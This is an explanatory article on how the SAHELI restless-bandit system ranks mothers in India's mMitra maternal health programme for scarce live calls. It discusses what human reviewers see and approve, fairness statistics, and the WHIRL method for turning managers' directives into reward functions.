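# Human Sign-off on AI Allocation Policies in Health Programmes

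## How an AI system comes to ration a health service, and what staff approve

mMitra is a free mobile-phone service in India that sends recorded health advice to pregnant women and new mothers. ARMMAN, the non-profit organisation that runs it, also employs people who telephone women whose listening has fallen off, and it has far fewer of these callers than it has women to call. In April 2022 it began using an AI system, SAHELI, to draw up the weekly list of whom to call. A rule of this kind, which decides at each round which people or facilities receive a limited service, is an allocation policy. Somebody in the organisation has to answer for it, and the practical question is what that person should examine and approve: each name on the list, or the rule that produces the names.

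### The programme and its weekly list

Health workers register women for mMitra at home or in a hospital. The women then get messages of a minute or two, matched to the stage of their pregnancy or the age of their baby. About nine in ten of them live below the World Bank's poverty line. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, report that roughly 22% drop out within three months. *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports that about 40% of enrolled women listen to no more than the first thirty seconds of half the calls they answer.

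A live call can often fix this, because the cause is often something simple, such as the woman forgetting that she enrolled, her husband having the phone when the message comes, or the programme having the wrong delivery date. ARMMAN tried text messages as a cheaper substitute, but live calls worked better. *Increasing Impact of Mobile Health Programs* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2022) reports a budget of 1,000 calls a week, while about 20,000 women enrolled every month. On those figures, ARMMAN could call about one in five new enrollees, and each only once.

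ARMMAN deployed SAHELI after a field trial, and by the time the research project behind it ended in the summer of 2025, the system had reached more than 350,000 mothers. At the start of each week, the software ranked the women and wrote the top of the ranking into ARMMAN's database. A phone app passed this list to the callers, who tried every woman on it up to three times.

People intervened very little in choosing who would get a call. The 2022 paper by Verma and colleagues records no manual intervention in the running of the system. Ismail, Thakkar and colleagues observed the deployment for six weeks, and their 2023 paper, *Public Health Calls for/with AI*, which calls the programme "mCare", describes a slightly larger human role. A staff member received the list of people the software had chosen and decided who would call them, dividing the list between call-centre workers and supervisors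 based in hospitals.

### The restless bandit

SAHELI's ranking comes from a model called the restless multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The model describes a gambler who faces a long row of slot machines and can play only a few of them each round. In the restless version, which the mathematician Peter Whittle introduced in 1988, the machines change whether or not anyone plays them. Similarly, some women in mMitra stop engaging and others start again whether or not they are called, and a call only changes the odds.

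In symbols, each woman is in one of two conditions each week. The condition s is 1 if she listened to at least one message for more than thirty seconds, and 0 if she did not. For each woman the programme takes one of two actions, a call or no call. Her transition probabilities P(s, action, s′) are the chances that she moves from condition s this week to condition s′ next week under each action. Two conditions and two actions make four numbers to estimate per woman. Calls are scarce, so with N women and a limit of K calls a week,

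a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N ≤ K,

where a is 1 for a woman who gets a call and 0 for one who does not. The last ingredient is the reward function, the numbers that tell the system how much each outcome for each person is worth. SAHELI's is as plain as it could be: R(s) = s. A week of listening earns 1 and a week of not listening earns 0. The system looks for the policy that earns the most in total over time, counting later weeks a little less than earlier ones by a discount factor γ.

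Finding the exact best policy for thousands of women is computationally hopeless (the problem is "PSPACE-hard"), so practitioners use a shortcut that Whittle proposed. Imagine that somebody pays the programme a small subsidy λ for every week in which it leaves one particular woman alone. If the subsidy is tiny, calling her is still the better choice. Raise it, and at some point calling and not calling are equally good. That break-even subsidy is her Whittle index. Formally,

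Q(s, no call) = λ + R(s) + γ × (expected future value if she gets no call)

Q(s, call) = R(s) + γ × (expected future value if she gets a call)

and the index W(s) is the smallest λ at which the two are equal. A high index means that leaving her alone this week would cost a lot. The policy calls the K women with the highest indices. This is a heuristic, though a good one: as *Whittle Index Policy for Three State Collapsing Bandits* (2026) notes, it has proved optimal in a range of settings in the limit of very large problems.

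The transition probabilities are the hard part in practice, because a newly enrolled woman has no history. The deployed version of 2022 got round this by sorting past participants into 20 clusters according to how they behaved when nobody called them. A new woman got the probabilities of whichever cluster her age, education, income and so on pointed to. Two conditions times 20 clusters is 40 Whittle indices, and the ranking of the whole population came down to those 40 numbers. You could print them on a single sheet. (Whether a programme manager could tell from the sheet who was going to be called is another matter.)

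### Two women and one call

An example with invented numbers shows how the ranking works. Asha and Bhavna have both stopped listening, and the programme can call only one of them. Asha finished school and has her own phone. Bhavna is poorer, her pregnancy is riskier, and her husband takes the phone to work.

| | Asha | Bhavna |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening next week without a call | 30% | 5% |
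| Chance of listening next week with a call | 70% | 25% |
| Gain from the call | 40 points | 20 points |
| Whittle index | 0.65 | 0.55 |

Suppose also that either woman, once she is listening, has an 80% chance of still listening the week after, call or no call, and that γ is 0.9. Setting the two Q's equal and solving for the subsidy gives

W(0) = γ × gain ÷ [1 − γ × (0.8 − chance of listening without a call)].

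For Asha that is 0.36 ÷ 0.55, or 0.65. For Bhavna it is 0.18 ÷ 0.325, or 0.55. Asha gets the call.

The index covers more than next week's gain. Bhavna's gain next week is only half of Asha's, but her index is well over half of Asha's because the calculation includes the likelihood of each coming back unaided, which Asha may well do and Bhavna almost certainly won't. Asha still ranks higher. Bhavna is worse off both in her life and in the model's own terms, but the index measures only how much listening a call will add.

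If there were only two women, Bhavna would get her turn soon enough. In a programme that can call one enrollee in five, many women like Asha are ahead of her. The pattern appeared in the first field study, *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021), in which the policy chose about 225 women a week out of 7,668. In the first week it chose all of them from four of the 40 clusters, and it consistently favoured clusters in which a call was likely to succeed. Women like Bhavna were common in that study, where 48% of the women had less than a 20% chance of resuming on their own in any given week.

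### The judgement inside R(s) = s

Now suppose someone at ARMMAN decides that a week of listening by Bhavna is worth 1.2 times a week of listening by Asha. Bhavna's index scales with the reward, so it rises from 0.55 to 0.66, and she gets the call. Only the reward function has changed; both women's situations and the model's predictions are the same as before.

The choice between the two women rested on the assumption that a week of listening is worth the same for each of them. This is a defensible value judgement, since it gets the most listening out of a fixed budget and spares everyone from deciding whose listening matters more, but ARMMAN's own staff did not share it. *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (Jain, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) reports from interviews at ARMMAN that the policy gave similar priority to mothers at very different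 levels of risk. This seemed wrong to the staff, because lower-risk mothers usually have other resources and people to turn to.

Other rewards and objectives were available. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) replaces the plain total with two objectives from the fairness literature. One concentrates on whichever group is doing worst; the other maximises the product of the groups' results, which penalises leaving any group near zero. In three simulated settings, these were up to several times more equitable than the standard approach, with a modest loss of total benefit. Because these alternatives exist, it is hard to describe R(s) = s as the absence of a choice, even for someone who doesn't prefer them.

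None of the accounts cited here describes anyone at ARMMAN agreeing that every woman's week should count the same. ARMMAN's experts did help to define engagement, including the thirty-second threshold, and Verma, Singh and colleagues (2023) report in *Expanding impact of mobile health programs* that review boards at both Google and ARMMAN gave ethical approval. ARMMAN also stated that it wanted SAHELI to favour women with less income and less schooling, but this aim never went into the objective. The researchers checked after deployment, found that the calls did favour these women, and left building the aim into the model as possible future work. The result is reassuring for those months, but it doesn't guarantee the same for the next cohort, because nothing in the reward function favours these women. Ismail and colleagues found something similar when they asked about fairness. Everyone treated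 it as a goal, and each new version of the model was supposed to be fairer than the last, but no one had written down what a fair model would be.

The first judgement depends on a second, that listening is the thing to maximise. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024) points out that SAHELI optimised listenership and researchers had always judged it by listenership, so the results would not have shown a gap between listening and health. The project did later survey mothers about their health behaviour. Because the model has only two conditions, it also puts a woman with a dangerous pregnancy and a woman with a routine one in the same condition if both missed this week's messages. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) says that the reward function has to include decision-makers' priorities, but that these tend to arrive as phrases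 like "prioritize older individuals", which don't specify how much older or how much priority.

### Approving the rule or approving the names

Case-level approval, in which a person checks the list before the calls go out, would take too much staff time. At two minutes per name, 1,000 names would take about 33 hours, most of a working week for one reviewer. That leaves out the women the system passed over, who are far more numerous and are the ones who might have a grievance. Callers generally reached women within three months of registration, so at 20,000 enrolments a month the pool could approach 60,000. Reviewing all of them at the same pace would take 2,000 hours a week, or fifty full-time staff. Jain and colleagues put the number of callers at a "few tens", so a programme that could hire fifty reviewers would do better to have them make calls.

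Reviewers' lack of time is a problem, but the main one is that individual files don't show how calls are divided among the women. Suppose a reviewer opens Asha's file. She has stopped listening and a call would probably bring her back, so she should get one. The same is true of the next file and the one after that. Every approval is reasonable, but by the end of the week Bhavna and the women like her have had no calls. If this is a fault, it lies in the proportion of calls each group receives.

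The callers could not catch it either. Their app displayed a woman's name, age, pregnancy dates and previous call attempts. ARMMAN preferred that callers not know her caste or religion, so that they would treat everyone alike. Callers could and did act on facts that no model had. One hospital supervisor told Ismail and colleagues about calling a number and reaching a man whose wife had died in childbirth. He was still receiving the programme's messages and wanted them to stop. Individual judgement is irreplaceable in a case like that, but staff exercise it after the system has made its selection, so it does not change who is selected.

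Policy-level sign-off means approving the whole rule. For SAHELI, the rule would include the reward function and the limit K, but also less conspicuous provisions. For example, the system skipped any woman who had not listened to a message in the past six weeks, on the reasoning that her number was probably wrong or out of service. This saves wasted calls, but it may also exclude women who have lost access to a phone for a while, and those women are likely to be among the poorest. A reviewer can spot this exclusion and ask about it by reading the rule, but not by reading the list of names, since these women never appear on it.

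ARMMAN made at least one decision of this sort while SAHELI was being prepared for use. The early rule allowed a repeat call after about a month. In pilot data, a first call brought back 30% of the women who had stopped listening, while a second call three weeks later brought back only 20%. After comparing these two percentages, ARMMAN's experts and the researchers together lengthened the gap to 12 weeks for every woman in the programme from then on. Policy-level approval is practical because one decision covers everyone, but this also makes it dangerous. Approving a bad rule does more harm than approving a bad name, which misdirects only one call. The rule misdirects calls every week until someone notices, including calls to women who had not yet enrolled when the reviewer approved it.

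### A four-step loop for sign-off

Jain and colleagues designed a procedure for ARMMAN that makes this kind of approval a routine step. The manager in charge of service calls sees statistics on which groups of women received calls over the past ten weeks. The manager then gives a directive about groups, such as "move calls from low-risk to high-risk women", and a learning algorithm, WHIRL, works out a new reward function to match. Next, a what-if preview simulates whom the changed policy would call and how listening would change. Finally, the manager approves the new policy or sends it back with a different directive, and the cycle repeats.

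This is the most complete published feedback loop of its kind, but ARMMAN has not been reported to use it. Jain and colleagues tested it in a simulation based on 2021 records, covering 2,127 women in Mumbai over ten weeks with 71 calls a week. The test did not affect who received calls. They write that "there is still more to be done before deployment", and that managers in other Indian states in particular should try the system because their priorities will probably differ. SAHELI itself had simpler oversight, with regular reviews with ARMMAN and later checks on who had received calls.

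## What reviewers see: statistics on who is served

The loop starts with tables. Jain and colleagues propose to show ARMMAN's service call manager how ten weeks of calls were distributed by income, education, language and kind of phone ownership. These are aggregate statistics, which count a policy's actions and results or give shares of them by group. The tables also show what condition women were in when they got their calls, which helps because a call to a woman who is already listening can achieve little. In a more detailed version, the researchers tracked each woman's last three weeks, which gives eight possible histories, so a manager could distinguish a woman who had missed one week from a woman who had missed all three.

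The first tables counted calls that ARMMAN really made in its 2021 field study, and they showed something that its staff objected to.

### The risk score

ARMMAN sums up a woman's circumstances in a risk score from 0 to 3:

risk score = E + I + P

*Context in Public Health for Underserved Communities* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the cut-offs that ARMMAN applied to its 2022 records. E is 1 if the woman's schooling went no further than grade nine. I is 1 if her household's income is in the two lowest brackets, up to 10,000 rupees a month. P is 1 if the phone belongs to her husband or the family. Bhavna, the poorer of the two women in the earlier example, scores at least 2. Asha scores 0, or 1 if her household is poor.

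The score's name is slightly misleading, since nothing in the score is medical. Jain and colleagues use it to discuss the risk of pregnancy complications, and ARMMAN has found that it correlates strongly with eventual health outcomes. But a prosperous graduate with her own phone and three earlier miscarriages scores 0, because the score ignores miscarriages even though the records include them.

In the 2021 records, a large percentage of the women who got calls had scores of 0 or 1. ARMMAN's staff considered them the wrong target, because a call does little for a woman who has other support.

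That percentage is hard to judge without knowing how many of the women eligible for calls were low-risk. Jain and colleagues count 597 high-risk women, meaning those with scores of 2 or 3. If those are all the high-risk women among the 2,127 who were eligible, the other 1,530 were low-risk, and random selection would have given them about 72% of the calls. So the finding doesn't establish that the policy favoured low-risk women. It may have ignored risk, which would fit the staff's complaint about similar priority. Ignoring risk would still be a failure by the staff's standard, since they wanted the policy to favour high-risk women. But a manager looking at raw counts could easily confuse a system that is biased against poor women with one that doesn't favour them enough.

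If calls to low-risk women added little, as the staff reasoned, it is unclear why the policy chose them, since it ranked women by how much listening a call was expected to add. The staff may have been thinking about health, while the model predicted only listening. A call may well get Asha listening again yet do little for her health, because she would have heard the same advice from a doctor or a sister. Or the model's transition probabilities may have been wrong. Reviewers can't tell these explanations apart from a count of calls.

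### Calls, access, benefit and health

Zhao (2026) points out in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that equality of action, opportunity, benefit and health outcome "imply different policies, especially under scarcity". In a programme like mMitra, the action is a call. Opportunity, or access, is the share of eligible women who get one. Benefit is the extra listening the calls cause, and the outcome is how healthy the women and babies are afterwards.

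Here is an invented example, with women registered at two hospitals:

| | East | West | Which looks underserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible women | 300 | 100 | |
| Actions: calls made | 60 | 40 | West |
| Access: share of eligible women called | 20% | 40% | East |
| Benefit: extra listeners per 100 eligible women | 10 | 8 | West |
| Outcome: share still taking iron tablets after the birth | 22% | 30% | East |

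All of these figures can be true at once. Suppose nobody gets more than one call. In East, half the calls bring back a woman who would not have returned without one, so 60 calls add 30 listeners. In West, only one call in five does this, so 40 calls add 8. More of West's women take iron because their hospital hands out the tablets free. A manager trying to correct the disparity could cite one row to justify moving calls to East and another to justify moving them to West. Zhao recommends that studies report several such measures and state which one they chose to equalise.

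The published figures on SAHELI, the deployed system, use different measures for different groupings of women. Verma and colleagues compared the women SAHELI chose for calls with everyone enrolled. Women with little or no schooling were 5.5% of those called and 2.8% of those enrolled. Women from households earning 5,000 to 10,000 rupees a month were almost 40% of those called and about 30% of those enrolled.

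This finding and the 2021 finding could both hold for a single policy, though they seem to contradict each other, because they use different measures. For example, women with little schooling can get twice their share of the calls while 94.5% of the calls go to other people. The data and the version of the model were also different.

The comparison with everyone enrolled also makes the system look somewhat better than it should. Most enrolled women may not need a call. In the 2021 data, ARMMAN ruled out 5,541 of 7,668 women because they were already listening well. Liang and colleagues note that women who cannot read and have no phone of their own are less likely to engage. If these women lapse more often, even a lottery among lapsed women would call them more than their share of enrolment. To find out whether SAHELI itself favoured them, reviewers would have to compare the women it called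 with the women it could have called.

Benefit is harder to measure, because it requires an estimate of what would have happened without the calls. Verma and colleagues followed 5,000 women under SAHELI and a matched group who got no live calls. After three months, the SAHELI group had listened for about 12 seconds more per woman, averaged over everyone in the group, including the many who were never called. The gain was 39 seconds among the quarter who had listened least beforehand, and women closer to delivery also gained more. This is reassuring about the women who had been listening least. But the researchers analysed benefit by earlier listening and stage of pregnancy, and used schooling and income only to analyse who was called, so their results don't show whether poor women gained as much as better-off ones.

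Verma and colleagues' review of the five-year project describes a survey that comes closest to measuring health outcomes. Health workers telephoned 3,024 mothers about three months after their due dates and completed 1,554 interviews. Some of the mothers had received calls earlier, while the others were similar women whom the software had picked but nobody had called. The interviewers did not know which group each mother was in. On whether they were still taking calcium tablets, the mothers who had received the earlier calls scored 0.31, against 0.24 for the others. The gap on iron tablets, 0.28 against 0.23, was small enough that chance could plausibly explain it.

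These results are for all the women together. Splitting them by risk score would not have helped much, because with four equal groups the margin of error in each would be twice as large. A gap like the one for calcium would then be too small to distinguish from chance.

The women ARMMAN most wants to reach can also have good recorded outcomes without benefiting. According to Liang and colleagues, ARMMAN expects women with scores of 2 or 3 to gain the most from a live call, but a woman with a score of 3 may not have the means to act on the advice. She could listen faithfully to a message about calcium, be unable to buy any, and still count as a success in a table of listening. This would be a milder case of the mistake made with an American care-management algorithm that used cost as a proxy for need.

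Another easily computed figure, each group's share of all the weeks of listening in the programme, is easy to misread. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, tested only in simulation, that reports this share. A group with 60% of the women will tend to have about 60% of the listening whether or not anyone calls them. Dividing by the size of the group would fix that, but a week when a woman would have listened anyway would still count the same as a week of listening that a call made possible.

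### When the group total looks right

Suppose the manager settles on a measure, decides that high-risk women should get more calls, and sees in the next table that they do. Jain and colleagues ran a simulation in which this would have been badly misleading. They wanted to know whether a person could write a suitable reward function by hand, without WHIRL. They tried an intuitive version:

| | Reward for a week of not listening | Reward for a week of listening |
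|---|---|---|
| Low-risk women (score 0 or 1) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| High-risk women (score 2 or 3) | 0 | 1 |

The system receives a reward of 0.3 for a low-risk woman whatever she does, so calling her gains nothing and her Whittle index is zero. The calls should therefore go to high-risk women, but 388 of the 597 high-risk women, about 65%, had no chance of getting one. Under the reward that WHIRL learned, only 7 of them had no chance.

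The reason lies in the second row of the table. High-risk women have the rewards 0 and 1, exactly as they did under the original R(s) = s. A woman's index depends only on her own rewards and transition probabilities, so every high-risk woman kept the index she had before, and the order among them stayed the same. The new reward removed their low-risk competitors and did nothing else. The extra calls went to the high-risk women who were already near the front, while women like Bhavna, for whom a call is less likely to work, were still too far back. (They were probably no better off under the old reward, when they had the low-risk women ahead of them as well.)

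A table of calls by risk score would show none of this. At 71 calls a week, ARMMAN makes 710 calls in ten weeks. If all of them go to the 597 high-risk women, the average is 1.2 calls each, and the policy looks generous. The average is the same if 209 of the women get about 3.4 calls each and the other 388 get none.

Reviewers can see the problem in the spread of call probabilities within the group. The programme simulates the policy many times, works out how often each woman gets a call, and plots the results as a histogram. If the group's total looks fair but the histogram has a tall bar at zero, the policy has shut out part of the group. Jain and colleagues drew such histograms from 60 simulated runs. If a probability of zero there means no call in any run, some of the 388 may have had a very small chance of a call, though this hardly changes the verdict on the reward. A woman with a 1%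 chance per run would more likely than not get no call in all 60.

The manager can use the call log to count the high-risk women who got no call. That count is useful, but it needs a benchmark. If ARMMAN drew 71 names a week at random from the 597 high-risk women, about 28% of them would still go ten weeks without a call. If it drew from all 2,127 eligible women, about 71% would. The reviewer needs the selection probabilities as well as the log to tell women who missed out in such a draw, despite having the same chance as everyone else, from the 388 who never had a chance.

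A ten-week window also hides repeated denials of service. If the policy passes over a woman in two consecutive windows, each table counts her only as not called. Zhao warns that an allocation that does little harm to anyone in a single round can produce inequity through repeated denials. Recording how long each woman has waited would make this visible.

### Combinations of traits, and traits nobody recorded

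Tables that take one trait at a time can all look balanced while a combination of traits goes unserved. Take 400 women, 100 in each cell below, and 40 calls (again, the numbers are invented):

| Calls received | Own phone | Husband's or family's phone |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling beyond grade nine | 0 | 20 |
| Schooling up to grade nine | 20 | 0 |

The calls split 20 and 20 both by schooling and by phone ownership. Yet the 100 women with both disadvantages got no calls, and a manager who looked at the two tables separately would have no reason to suspect it.

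ARMMAN's risk score would reveal this case because it adds the traits together. But a score of 1 can mean either a poor woman with good schooling and her own phone, or a well-off woman whose husband keeps the phone. These women may need quite different help, and a policy could neglect either group without the total for score 1 looking unusual.

If reviewers tabulate every combination of traits, the groups soon become tiny. The three traits in the risk score make 8 combinations. Adding two languages and whether the woman was listening makes 32, with an average of 66 women in each. Jain and colleagues had 13 features for every woman. Even if each were a yes or no, there would be 8,192 combinations, nearly four times the number of women. So somebody has to decide in advance which combinations matter, and that probably calls for people who know the women's lives as well as people who know the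 data.

Reviewers cannot check any combination that includes a trait nobody recorded. ARMMAN deliberately does not collect caste or religion for mMitra. This protects women's privacy and keeps the information from the model, but it also means that nobody can tabulate calls by caste or religion. Verma and colleagues cite the responsible-AI principles of NITI Aayog, an Indian government body, which require non-discrimination on these grounds. They checked schooling and income instead, which are reasonable markers of disadvantage but cannot show whether the model treats castes differently. A model that has never been given a woman's caste may still do so if caste is correlated with language, income or schooling, all of which ARMMAN records.

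Collecting the data for everyone would create a sensitive database that might do more harm than the unfairness it was meant to detect. A more cautious option would be to separately survey a sample of consenting women, keep their answers away from the callers and the model, and compare call rates once.

Researchers also choose what to leave out. Behari and colleagues had 43 features per woman and set aside pregnancy history, even though it was available and anonymised, to focus on social and economic groups. That may be sensible for their purpose, but a manager using a display built on the same choice could not see whether women with earlier miscarriages were getting calls.

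### How much of a gap is chance

Small groups bring a further difficulty. As an illustration (the calculation is not from Jain and colleagues, though the programme's size is), take a group of 40 women, perhaps the speakers of a minority language. With 710 calls over ten weeks among 2,127 eligible women, equal treatment would give the group

710 × 40 ÷ 2,127 ≈ 13 calls.

The group's total number of calls would rarely be exactly 13. If ARMMAN drew the names by lot each week, the total would fall between about 7 and 21 in 95% of cases, so one group of 40 might get 7 calls and another 21 without the system favouring either. If nobody could get a second call within the ten weeks, the range would narrow to about 8 to 19.

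A manager who doesn't know this can go wrong in two ways. The first is to see unfairness where there is none. In a table of 32 groups, all treated equally, one or two will typically fall outside their 95% range by chance, and these are the ones a manager notices. A directive to correct them would reallocate calls for no reason.

The second mistake is worse for the women concerned. Zhao writes that "a noisy parity result is not evidence of equal effect". Suppose the group of 40 has only half the chance of a call that other women have. It can then expect between 6 and 7 calls, but about half the time its total will be 7 or more, which is within the range that equal treatment allows, so the manager would see nothing unusual.

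Printing the range next to each count would prevent much of the first mistake and at least warn reviewers of the second. Waiting for more data also helps. Over 40 weeks, the same group would get about 53 calls on average under equal treatment, with a range of roughly 40 to 68. If it were getting half its fair share, it would get about 27, clearly below that range. But 40 weeks is about the length of a pregnancy. By then, many of the women the policy had passed over would have given birth, and a correction would come in time only for women who enrolled after them.

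## Turning a reviewer's instruction into a changed policy

A service call manager who has read the tables can ask in one sentence for calls to be moved from risk groups 0 and 1 to risk groups 2 and 3, but the software can't use that sentence directly. To change who gets calls, somebody has to change the rewards used to calculate the Whittle indices. With 2,127 women and two conditions each, that means choosing 4,254 rewards.

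Nobody would fill these in one at a time, but shortcuts are also hard to get right, partly because rewards attach to conditions rather than to calls. A manager who wants more calls for women who have stopped listening might give that condition a high reward, which would have the opposite effect. The index measures the gain from getting a woman out of her present condition, so the higher the reward for that condition, the less reason there is to call her. Even a rule that sends calls to the right group can divide them badly within it, as happened with the hand-written reward that left 388 high-risk women with no chance of a call.

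WHIRL, short for Whittle-IRL, works out the numbers from the manager's sentence. Jain and colleagues presented it at a conference in Kyoto in November 2024 as the first inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm for restless bandits.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain examples of good behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Ng and Russell formalised the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The method is attractive because people often find it easier to show what they want than to put numbers on it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance,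 hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the inferred preferences improved route quality by 16–24%.

But many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, which is why *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem "inherently ill-posed". Bhavna, the poorer of the two women in the earlier example, got the call once the reward was set to 1.2 for a week in which she listened and 0 for a week in which she didn't. Rewards of 6.2 and 5 would give her the same index, and so would 1 and −0.2, because the index depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Someone who could see only who got calls couldn't tell which rewards were in use, and the choice among these pairs wouldn't change next week's calls.

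ARMMAN also had no examples to learn from. Google could observe travellers choosing routes, but no manager can write out ten weeks of ideal call lists for thousands of women, and the 2021 records show the policy that the staff objected to. WHIRL therefore makes its own examples by editing the real records to match the manager's directive.

### Editing ten weeks of calls

The directive has to become two functions in the software. One, f_source, picks out the women that calls should move away from in a given week. The other, f_target, picks out the women who should get them. Both can use fixed traits, such as income or language, and changing ones, such as whether a woman listened last week or how long ago she last got a call. Jain and colleagues worked closely with public health experts in defining these functions. For each week in the records, the algorithm then does the following:

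1. It lists the women in the source group who got a call.
2. It lists the women in the target group who did not.
3. It takes a call from a random woman on the first list and gives it to a woman on the second, and repeats this until one of the lists runs out.

Take one week with 71 calls, and suppose that 51 went to low-risk women and 20 to high-risk women, which is roughly what a lottery would produce. If there were 597 high-risk women in all, 577 of them got no call that week. The algorithm gives the 51 calls to 51 of these women, so each has a chance of 51 ÷ 577, or about 9%. The edited week still has 71 calls, but they all go to high-risk women. (In the edit that Jain and colleagues ran, a few calls stayed with low-risk women, which they put down to the randomness in the procedure.)

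The algorithm does the same for the other nine weeks, and can then start again from the real records to make another edited copy. It needs several copies because each one depends heavily on chance. In an edited copy, a high-risk woman who had no calls in the real records has a 9% chance of getting a call each week, so she has about a 40% chance of getting none in ten weeks. If WHIRL learned from that copy alone, it could treat that chance result as the manager's preference.

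The choice is random because the manager didn't say which high-risk women should get the calls. If the algorithm chose the oldest women, or those most likely to respond, WHIRL would also learn that preference, which nobody asked for. Jain and colleagues justify the random choice by the principle of maximum entropy, which E. T. Jaynes introduced in 1957: among the possibilities that fit what you know, choose the one that assumes the least beyond it. Here, that means making every way of handing out the calls equally likely, and they give a short proof that their edit does so.

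The published pseudocode randomly picks the woman who loses a call, but it doesn't specify the order in which it considers the women who might gain one, and that order matters for this proof. If it took them in database order, the women at the top would get the calls every week. Anyone who reimplements the algorithm should shuffle the list of candidates.

Random reassignment is neutral about traits the manager didn't mention, but it implies that calls should be spread evenly among high-risk women, regardless of how much a call would help each one. A woman whom a call would barely help is as likely to get one as a woman whom it would bring back. The old policy gave calls to the women with whom they achieved most. The manager may well prefer an even spread, but the instruction "move calls to risk groups 2 and 3" doesn't specify one.

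This choice affects the rewards. Suppose another high-risk woman, Chhaya, has an index of 0.72 under the old reward, compared with Bhavna's 0.55. A week of listening by Bhavna must then earn 1.3 times the reward of a week by Chhaya for the two women to have the same chance of a call. WHIRL can make this adjustment because it can set a different reward for each woman, which is probably why it excluded so few high-risk women.

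### Fitting rewards to the edited records

WHIRL starts with a reward of zero for every woman in every condition, so all the indices are also zero and every woman is equally likely to get a call. It then improves the rewards in rounds, and Jain and colleagues found that 30 rounds were enough.

Each round begins by computing Whittle indices from the current rewards and the transition probabilities. Normally the programme would then call the 71 women with the highest indices. With this strict cut-off, a small change in one woman's reward usually leaves the list unchanged, so the algorithm has no information about whether the change was in the right direction. WHIRL therefore uses a "soft top-K" selection, in which a woman's probability of getting a call rises smoothly with her index. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2022) had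 already used this method with Whittle indices for a different purpose. If Asha and Bhavna have indices of 0.65 and 0.55 and there is one call between them, their probabilities might be 73% and 27%, depending on how soft the selection is. The strict cut-off would give 100% and 0%.

The next step is to score the rewards by asking how likely these probabilities were to produce the edited records. The score is a log-likelihood:

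Eval = Σ_τ Σ_i Σ_h log P(a_{i,h} | s_h, π)

The sums run over the edited copies τ, the women i and the weeks h. In each term, a is 1 if the edited record gives the woman a call that week and 0 if it doesn't, s_h is the condition of all the women that week, and π is the current soft policy. The full likelihood would also include the probability of each woman moving from one condition to the next, but WHIRL can leave this out because it doesn't depend on the rewards.

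Suppose an edited record gives the one call to Bhavna. Under the current rewards, the probability that Bhavna gets it is 27%, and so is the probability that Asha goes without. Adding the logs of these two probabilities gives a score of about −2.6. If Bhavna's reward for listening rises from 1 to 1.2, her probability of getting the call rises to about 53% and the score rises to −1.3. A score closer to zero means the records are more likely, so the change is in the right direction.

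WHIRL doesn't have to try out changes like this one by one. It uses gradient ascent, which calculates how the score would respond to a small change in each of the 4,254 numbers and then adjusts them all at once. The calculation uses the chain rule:

dEval/dR = (dEval/dπ) × (dπ/dW) × (dW/dR)

The three factors, from right to left, are how much the indices W change with the rewards R, how much the selection probabilities change with the indices, and how much the score changes with the probabilities. Adding 1 to Bhavna's reward for listening adds 0.55 to her index, so the right-hand factor for that reward is 0.55.

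That factor is generally the difficult one, because software usually finds a Whittle index by trial and error, testing different subsidies until calling and not calling have equal value, and such a search has no obvious derivative. Wang and colleagues solved this by using the fact that, once the best action in each condition is known, the index is the solution to a small set of linear equations, one more than the number of conditions. The software can differentiate that solution. They applied this method to transition probabilities, and WHIRL applies it to rewards.

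If every edited record gave the call to Bhavna, her reward would keep rising each round. Because some records give the call to other women, her reward levels off when her probability of a call roughly matches how often she gets one across the copies.

The resulting rewards are a means of steering calls, so a manager has to judge them by where the calls go. Reading the list would not be a useful way to approve it, because WHIRL starts from zero and nothing in it preserves the idea that listening is good. For a low-risk woman who loses all her calls, a negative reward for listening would fit the edited records well, though nobody at ARMMAN wants her to stop listening.

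The list also covers only the women in the records. Jain and colleagues propose using the new rewards for those same women from week 11 onwards. Thousands of women join mMitra every week, and each would need a reward from another source.

### Tests on invented and real records

Jain and colleagues first tested WHIRL on problems where they knew the right answer. They generated random rewards and transition probabilities, let a soft Whittle policy choose whom to call, and gave the records to WHIRL and two older methods, maximum-entropy IRL and a Bayesian method called MAP-BIRL. They then measured how far each learned policy's selection probabilities were from the true ones. With two people, one call per round and three rounds, averaged over 64 runs, WHIRL came significantly closer than either of the other methods as the number of example records grew.

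The problems were this small because the older methods cannot handle larger ones. They treat the whole population as a single system and must account for every combination of individual conditions. Six people with two possible conditions each make 64 combinations, and both methods became unusable beyond six people. For 2,127 women, the number of combinations has 641 digits. WHIRL deals with each woman separately, except in the step where they compete for calls, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of women. With 50, 100 and 200 people, it learned nearly optimal policies from only three example records.

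These results are good evidence that WHIRL can recover the kind of policy it assumes, since a soft Whittle policy produced the examples. The edited ARMMAN records come from random reassignment and have no true rewards to compare with. On the real data, Jain and colleagues could check only whether calls and listening changed in line with the directive.

Using ARMMAN's 2021 records, they applied the directive to move calls from low-risk to high-risk women and simulated the next ten weeks 60 times under the old rewards and under the new ones. Calls shifted strongly from low-risk to high-risk women. High-risk women listened somewhat more, while low-risk women listened less.

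They then tried more complicated directives:

| Directive | Change in calls | Change in listening |
|---|---|---|
| Move at most 30 calls a week from low-risk to high-risk women | +18% to high-risk women | +0.3% |
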